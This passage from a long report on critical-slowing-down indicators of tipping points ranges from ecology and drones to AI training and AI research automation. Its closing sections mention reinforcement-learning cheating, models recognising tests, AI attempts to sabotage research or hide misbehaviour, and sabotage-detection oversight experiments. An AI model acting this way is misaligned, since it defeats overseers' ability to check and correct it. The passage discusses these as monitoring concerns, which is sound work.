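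Most indicators did no better than chance. The best group, which combined data from several species, classified 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly ones correctly, but the uncertainty ranges for both figures included 50%. One common method of calculating indicators for single species classified only 29% of yearly records correctly.

A machine-learning detector called EWSNet shows why a high detection rate can mislead. One version correctly classified 92% of the monthly records that led to a jump but only 20% of those that didn't. If those rates applied to all 286 records, it would raise about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. Only 17% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for records picked at random. Another version, trained on rescaled data, raised fewer false alarms but caught only 12% of the jumps.

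One source of false alarms is stronger noise, which also raises variance because V = σ²/(2k). In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) simulated six systems, comparing runs in which the system moved toward a tipping point with runs in which it stayed where it was while the noise temporarily grew. Using variance to tell the two sets of runs apart worked about as well as guessing.

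In theory, autocorrelation should help here, since e^(−k) doesn't depend on the strength of the noise. But better instruments can raise the measured autocorrelation even when the system hasn't changed. Suppose k is 0.5 and measurement error contributes as much variance as the system itself. The measured autocorrelation is then 0.30. If a new sensor removes the error, it doubles to 0.61 and the measured variance falls by half. Dakos and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the two indicators move in opposite directions, which suggests a change in the instruments rather than in the system.

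Neural networks trained on simulated tipping points can combine many such clues, but their performance varies. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues, 2022) tested one on abrupt shifts in four climate models. Its chance of ranking a real case above a false one ranged from below 50%, which is worse than guessing, to 90%. Some of the shifts may not have involved a bifurcation, in which case the network had no signal to detect.

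### What the indicators require

Researchers estimate k from a stretch of data, during which k should stay almost constant, so the drift toward the bifurcation must be much slower than the system's recovery. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes this kind of tipping as occurring under slow change and weak noise. As k approaches zero, recovery slows until any steady drift is too fast, so the theory is least accurate just before the bifurcation.

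Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, used a laser to show how the speed of approach to a threshold affects the warning sign. A laser starts to emit light when the power supplied to it passes a threshold. At constant power, the light recovered most slowly from a brief disturbance right at the threshold. When they raised the power continuously, the slowest recovery came after the threshold, too late to serve as a warning. By their calculation, it came 1.6% above the threshold at the slowest of three speeds, 3.2% above at twice that speed and 6.4% above at four times that speed.

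The noise also has to be weak, because the equation dx/dt = −kx holds only near the stable state and large disturbances push the system away from it. Strong noise can make a system flicker, or switch back and forth between two stable states before it tips. Flickering can itself be a warning. The neural network in *Echoes Before Collapse* detected it in three real records, including one that covers the end of a wet period in Africa thousands of years ago, but missed it in two others.

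Longer records are needed as a system nears its tipping point, because slower fluctuations provide fewer independent readings. For the simple system above, the typical relative error in the estimated variance is √(2/(kT)), where T is the length of the record. When T is 100, the error is 14% for k = 1 and 45% for k = 0.1. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes the same difficulty in yeast. Populations were stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600, but locating the tipping point between them, at about 1,505, required a fitted model. In the simulations in *No warning for slow transitions*, systems that responded more slowly produced fewer significant signals from records of the same length. Missing readings and outliers can distort the indicators further, according to *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based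 resilience indicators*.

Finally, the measured variable has to be one whose recovery slows near the threshold. In an earlier experiment, researchers disturbed the laser's power supply and found no slowing below the threshold. Marconi and colleagues explain that this disturbance changes the energy stored in the laser but not the light, and the stored energy recovers at the same rate however close the threshold is. In their own experiment, they disturbed the light directly. Someone monitoring a lake or an economy usually has no equations that identify the right variable. If several pressures act on a system at once, the indicators can contradict each other.

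### When no warning should be expected

Ashwin and colleagues divide tipping into three kinds by cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a slow change in conditions removes the stable state, as when the messaging service's gain drifts below 2. The indicators are designed for this kind.

In noise-induced tipping, conditions stay the same and a chance disturbance pushes the system over the border. If the gain stays at 2.5 and an outage drives away 1,600 of the service's 2,000 users, the remaining 400 are too few for it to survive. The recovery rate stayed at 0.6 until the outage, so even perfect measurements would have given no warning. Real cases can combine changing conditions with a chance disturbance, as when a falling gain left the service unable to survive a smaller loss. The indicators may then show the growing vulnerability, but not when a fatal loss will occur.

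In rate-induced tipping, as in the earlier example of human control, the stable state still exists, but conditions change too fast for the system to reach or follow it. Suppose the stable state in the saddle-node equation moves at a steady speed r while μ stays at 1. The stable state's own recovery rate is always 2. At a speed of 0.9, the system follows at a fixed distance, but at 1.1 it keeps falling further behind. Ashwin and colleagues found a similarly narrow margin in a simple model of the Earth's temperature. When they moved the model's settings between the same two points, the climate recovered at a rate of 0.18 but not at 0.19.

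Some rate-induced tipping may still give a warning. In the saddle-node example, the system returns to its path behind the moving stable state at a rate of 2√(μ − r), which falls toward zero as the speed r approaches μ. If the speed rises gradually, an observer who knows the path could detect the slowing. This works because the motion is steady, and Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to expect the standard indicators to work when the speed changes in a more complicated way.

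Even a gradual loss of stability doesn't always cause slowing, so a system that shows no slowing may still be close to a transition. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which a slow change narrows the basin of attraction instead of flattening it. Recovery then gets faster before the transition, and both variance and autocorrelation fall.

### Slowing without a jump

Recovery also slows before changes that involve no jump. In the town where one recommendation is enough, the recovery rate at the upper state is 1 − 1/g, which falls to zero as the gain approaches the transcritical bifurcation at 1. At a gain of 1.16, the rate is 0.14, the same as in the other town at a gain of 2.02. Equally strong noise would produce the same variance and autocorrelation in both towns, although the first is about to lose its last 160 users gradually and the second is about to lose 1,000 suddenly.

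This affects some of the evidence for the indicators. Marconi and colleagues' laser has a transcritical bifurcation at its threshold, and Dai and colleagues think a well-known experiment on the extinction of water fleas probably involved one too. In both cases the slowing signaled a real threshold, but not a jump to a distant state. To tell which kind of threshold lies ahead, researchers need separate evidence of a second stable state, such as the hysteresis that De Marzo and colleagues found in groups of AI agents.

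## Early-warning indicators applied to AI

Early-warning indicators work best on a system that recovers quickly from small disturbances and has sensors that record it often. Drones meet both conditions and provide the best evidence that the indicators can work on technology. There is less evidence that they work on model training, groups of AI agents or people's reliance on AI. AI research as a whole would recover so slowly that measuring its feedback loop directly is more promising than using these indicators.

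### Drones that lose stability

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors and an onboard controller that keeps adjusting their speeds to hold it level. If the corrections come too late or are too strong, they enlarge the drone's wobbles, and it crashes or shoots upward. Engineers call this loss of control, which here means physical instability, not AI escaping human authority.

In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) cut pieces off a drone's propeller blades to bring it closer to that point. The drone consistently shot upward at about 30% blade damage, and occasionally lost control at 15% in demanding conditions. They made 247 flights with 0%, 10% or 15% damage and calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of the rotor speeds. At 10% damage, the drone followed its path almost as closely as an undamaged one, but the autocorrelation had already risen.

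A reading from the damaged drone was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15%, compared with the 50% expected if damage had no effect. Readings from many flights together therefore show the damage clearly, but a single reading at 10% damage is only slightly better than chance. The method also requires readings from a healthy drone for comparison, and it doesn't show how much more damage the drone could survive. If a drone were close to instability when new, its owner could mistake a dangerous reading for a normal one.

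A later study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), used the indicator to forecast when control would fail. Its program measures autocorrelation over shorter and longer stretches of recent data, then compares the results with readings from normal flights and with the values near 1 that theory predicts close to instability. If the shorter stretches look dangerous first, the program uses the difference in length to estimate how much time is left before control fails.

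Researchers tested an early-warning program on recordings of 91 real losses of control by four drones, most of which had been spinning at up to 2,000 degrees a second. The program gave up to 0.9 seconds' warning, averaging about 0.44 seconds on one drone. A person could do little in that time, but that drone's controller runs 4,000 times a second. On another drone, the program warned of all 34 losses of control before they happened but also raised false alarms on two of 11 normal flights. With most of its settings unchanged, it detected the uncontrolled climbs of two other drones in all eight flights where they occurred.

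Autocorrelation can rise before a controller starts to fail. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller balancing a pole on a moving cart and strengthened the force that tips the pole over. At twice the normal strength, the pole stayed up in all 100 simulations, but the median autocorrelation had risen from 0.74 to 0.79. At three times the normal strength, the pole fell in 98 of 100.

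The same team's real flights revealed a weakness of the method. A drone that had lost 14.5% of one rotor's thrust gave the same readings as a healthy one while hovering. The readings differed only when the drones flew figure-eights. After a loss of 21.5%, the drone crashed in three of five figure-eight flights and repeatedly shot upward in the other two. The indicators describe stability under current conditions, so a gentle test can miss a weakness that matters under stress. They also give no warning of a sudden, catastrophic fault.

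These successes depend on conditions that are rare elsewhere. Engineers know what state the drone should return to, its sensors take hundreds of readings a second, and researchers can destabilize it as often as they like.

### Sudden changes during training

Training a model also produces long, detailed records, but tests of warning signs are few and small. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports an experiment with DINO, a method of training image models without labels. The warning sign was a change in β/β_c, a ratio that compares the state of training with a critical value from bifurcation theory. After two normal passes through the training data, the researchers changed the training method. In the gradual cases, the ratio became abnormal about eight passes before the model's accuracy did. When they removed a component that stabilizes training, the ratio changed within one batch of images, while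 the model's training error still looked normal.

The researchers ran the experiment only once for each change and chose the alarm thresholds after seeing the results, so it can't show how often the signal would fail or raise false alarms. One of the changes that set off the alarm later improved the model's accuracy, so the ratio may detect change well, but it doesn't distinguish harm from improvement.

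Some changes may come without any slowing beforehand. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) studies loops in which a model trains on its own output and loses variety. For the class of loops in its model, the loss is a first-order transition, meaning a sudden jump, and the paper argues that variance and autocorrelation don't rise first. But a system can slow before a jump, as the messaging service that needs two recommendations shows, so the result may not extend to real training loops outside the paper's model.

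*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests treating reasoning training itself as a bifurcation, and proposes tracking how reliably a model carries out steps and how varied its plans are. It presents this as future research and has no results yet.

Counting instances of a bad behavior that spreads during reinforcement learning may work better than any early-warning indicator. In the earlier example of cheating, honesty was never a stable state, so an indicator would have had no loss of stability to detect. By step 24, about one answer in 1,000 was a cheat, so a test of 10,000 answers would have found about ten cheats, 73 steps before cheating reached half of all answers. Counting requires a reliable way to recognize a cheat, which is often the hard part.

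### Groups of AI agents

De Marzo and colleagues measured when groups of agents switched opinions and whether they switched back, but not how quickly a group recovers from a small disturbance. Their update rule does predict it. If agents each answer once per round on average, the group's opinion m changes according to

dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m

and the recovery rate at a stable state is k = 1 − β(1 − m²). With conformity, β, at 2, the state that the model is biased against vanishes when the bias, h, reaches about 0.266. The table gives the predicted recovery times in that state.

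| Bias h | Stable opinion m | Recovery time 1/k, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.87 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | −0.80 | 3.5 |
| 0.265 | −0.74 | 11 |

Most of the slowing comes so late that a group of 50 would probably never show it. At a bias of 0.25, random choices would make the group's opinion vary with a standard deviation of about 0.16, and the border would be only 0.22 away, so the group would soon switch by chance. In a group of 5,000, the standard deviation would be a tenth as large, and the group could stay in place long enough for an observer to see the slowing. Simulations in *Indirect tipping* (2026) fit this prediction. When a committed minority overturned a convention shared by 100, 1,000 or 10,000 agents, the process was more predictable in larger populations.

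*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did look for slowing in a simulated community of 25 agents. Each agent had to consume about one unit of resources a day to survive, and agents could share resources or attack one another. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken particular values, then estimated how the population tended to change at each size. They found a stable population size and a lower threshold below which the community tended to collapse. The gap between the two was 19 agents without any prompting about values, and 5.4 when the prompts weakened benevolence.

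The lag-1 autocorrelation of the population was 0.985 nearer the tipping point and 0.958 farther from it. If the population recovers at a steady rate, these values correspond to recovery times of 66 and 23 days. This is weak evidence of slower recovery, because a population in steady decline would also have a high autocorrelation. The researchers call their analysis an empirical diagnostic, not a proof, and say that the thresholds depend on the model behind the agents.

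The estimate of the gap is more useful than the autocorrelation because it shows roughly how many agents the community could lose and still recover. Making that estimate requires many runs, including some that collapse, which is possible in a simulation but not with groups of agents that a company relies on.

### People's reliance on AI

In Jolakoski and colleagues' model of human and machine intelligence, recovery slows as the system approaches the saddle-node bifurcation. The recovery rate is proportional to the remaining distance raised to the power 0.462, close to the square root that theory predicts. After the system has covered 90% of the distance from a given starting point to the bifurcation, recovery takes nearly three times as long as it did at the start.

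Measuring this slowing would be hard because, by the model's coefficients, recovery takes about 20 years even without AI. Estimating the variance of such a system to within about 20% would take a record of roughly 1,000 years. Researchers could instead follow thousands of people for a shorter time, but the model has no random variation and no differences between people. Jolakoski and colleagues say it would need both before anyone could use the slowing for monitoring. Ordinary test scores would be a better warning, since in the model they fall to disastrous levels long before the bifurcation.

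### The AI research loop

Burtsev's equation describes how a small lead in AI research grows or fades, so it also determines how long a lead takes to fade when the reproduction number, R, is below 1. Burtsev doesn't report these recovery times. The figures below are a separate calculation from his equation, with a damping rate, vσ, of 1 a year and a delay, τ, of six months. For a lead that fades at a steady rate k, the equation becomes

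1 − k = R · e^(k/2)

The recovery time, 1/k, is how long the lead takes to shrink to about 37% of its size.

| Reproduction number R | Recovery rate k, per year | Recovery time, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 | 14.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.034 | 30 |

Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the loop's strength, about 0.6, would imply a recovery time of around three years. Weaker damping would make recovery slower. At the start of Burtsev's scenario without feedback, the damping rate is only 1/12 a year, so the recovery time for a lead would be 12 years even with R at zero.

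AI changes much faster than this. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help doubled between March and October 2026. The strength of the loop could therefore change several times during a single recovery, so researchers would have no steady recovery rate to estimate.

The data would also contain too few independent observations. With R at 0.5, ten years of data would leave an error of about 70% in the estimated variance, and reducing the error to 20% would take about 130 years. With R at 0.9, reducing it to 20% would take more than 700 years. Daily readings wouldn't help much, because readings taken close together mostly record the same fluctuation.

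Growth can cause false alarms. AI capability has no fixed level to return to, so an analyst has to subtract a trend and study what remains. Suppose capability rises smoothly as the square of time, with no random variation, and the analyst subtracts the best-fitting straight line. The remainder has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.50 over ten yearly readings and 0.75 over twenty. That looks like slowing recovery, even though nothing disturbed the system. A more flexible trend line would remove the problem, but it could also remove the slow fluctuations that would reveal real slowing.

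Research could also cross the threshold without approaching it gradually. In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough that raises the limit of the current research paradigm immediately raises R. With capability at 0.5, a limit of 1 and a feedback gain of 3, R is 0.75. Raising the limit to 1.5 doubles R to 1.5. Even perfect measurements of recovery before the breakthrough would have given no warning.

### Measuring the loop directly

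Burtsev recommends measuring the parts of the self-improvement loop instead of inferring its state from growth curves. The measurements would include how much research productivity rises when AI improves, how much of that gain reaches the next system, how long a development cycle takes and how far advances spread between organizations. He considers the most informative signal to be whether each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

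A company could track part of this feedback loop by running an experiment at every release. It would give the new model to randomly chosen teams, keep the other teams on the old one, and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a productivity gain of about 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If three successive releases each scored one point higher on the index and raised research productivity by 6%, 9% and 12%, they would imply loop strengths of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

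The company would have this trend after three releases instead of a century. The level would still be uncertain, because the 15% depends on disputed estimates of the return to research, but an error that affected every measurement in the same proportion would not change the trend's direction. The return to research could fall at the same time, so the company would have to keep updating that estimate too.

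*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which address whether people are keeping control, which loop strength doesn't measure. Its central concept is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, for example by giving people better monitoring tools. It could also widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or by leaving fewer researchers who know the systems well enough to spot errors.

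Companies could start with lists of what AI systems may do without approval, surveys on AI's role in major decisions, and records of how researchers spend their time. Counting attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehavior would take more work, because companies would first have to define and detect such attempts. The share of AI-produced work that later turns out to be faulty, broken down by how closely people had reviewed it, is the most demanding metric and tracks the gap most directly.

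Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, because more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be much more worrying if faults in AI-produced work were also rising. Each metric also has weaknesses. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and companies may publish only flattering results, so the researchers suggest that companies report some of the data to governments confidentially. Even complete data wouldn't show where a tipping point lies, or whether one exists. A widening oversight gap is a reason to act even if there is no tipping point, but rising autocorrelation matters only if it signals a real one.

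### Small deliberate disturbances

Measuring recovery directly means disturbing a system and timing its return, which Marconi and colleagues note is often difficult. In AI research, direct measurement could be practical for parts of the process that recover within days or months.

A company could give randomly chosen teams extra computing power for a month, then check whether the tools they built made them more productive in the next development cycle. In Burtsev's equation, the feedback from a lead arrives after one delay, so researchers could estimate the gain after about six months, without waiting years for the lead to fade. The main difficulty is that teams share their improvements, so the comparison teams would benefit too. Temporary cuts would be harder to interpret, because researchers can move chips to other work, as they did when OpenAI restricted its Astra models.

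Withdrawing AI for a week every few months would test how much people depend on it. If staff took longer each time to regain their old speed, their dependence would be growing. A company with hundreds of researchers would collect hundreds of recovery times in each round. However, the test itself could reduce that dependence, because regular practice without AI might preserve people's skills.

Human review may suit this approach best. Suppose reviewers can check 100 code changes a day and AI agents submit 80. A one-time surge of 100 extra changes takes five days to clear. If the agents submit 95 a day, the same surge takes 20 days to clear, and at 99 it takes 100 days. The backlog looks normal between surges, but the longer recovery times show that review is close to its limit. Above 100 submissions a day, the backlog grows indefinitely.

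Speed alone isn't enough, because reviewers under pressure might clear a backlog by approving changes without reading them. The oversight experiments that Chan and colleagues propose would help detect this. Researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a sealed copy of a company's research environment, then count how often the company's checks catch the sabotage.

Any such test should start small, because a disturbance that is harmless far from a border can be fatal near it, as the dose of salt was for some of Dai and colleagues' yeast. Slow recovery doesn't prove that a second stable state exists. To look for one, a company could overload review in a sealed environment, return submissions to their earlier rate, and check whether reviewers catch as many faults as before.
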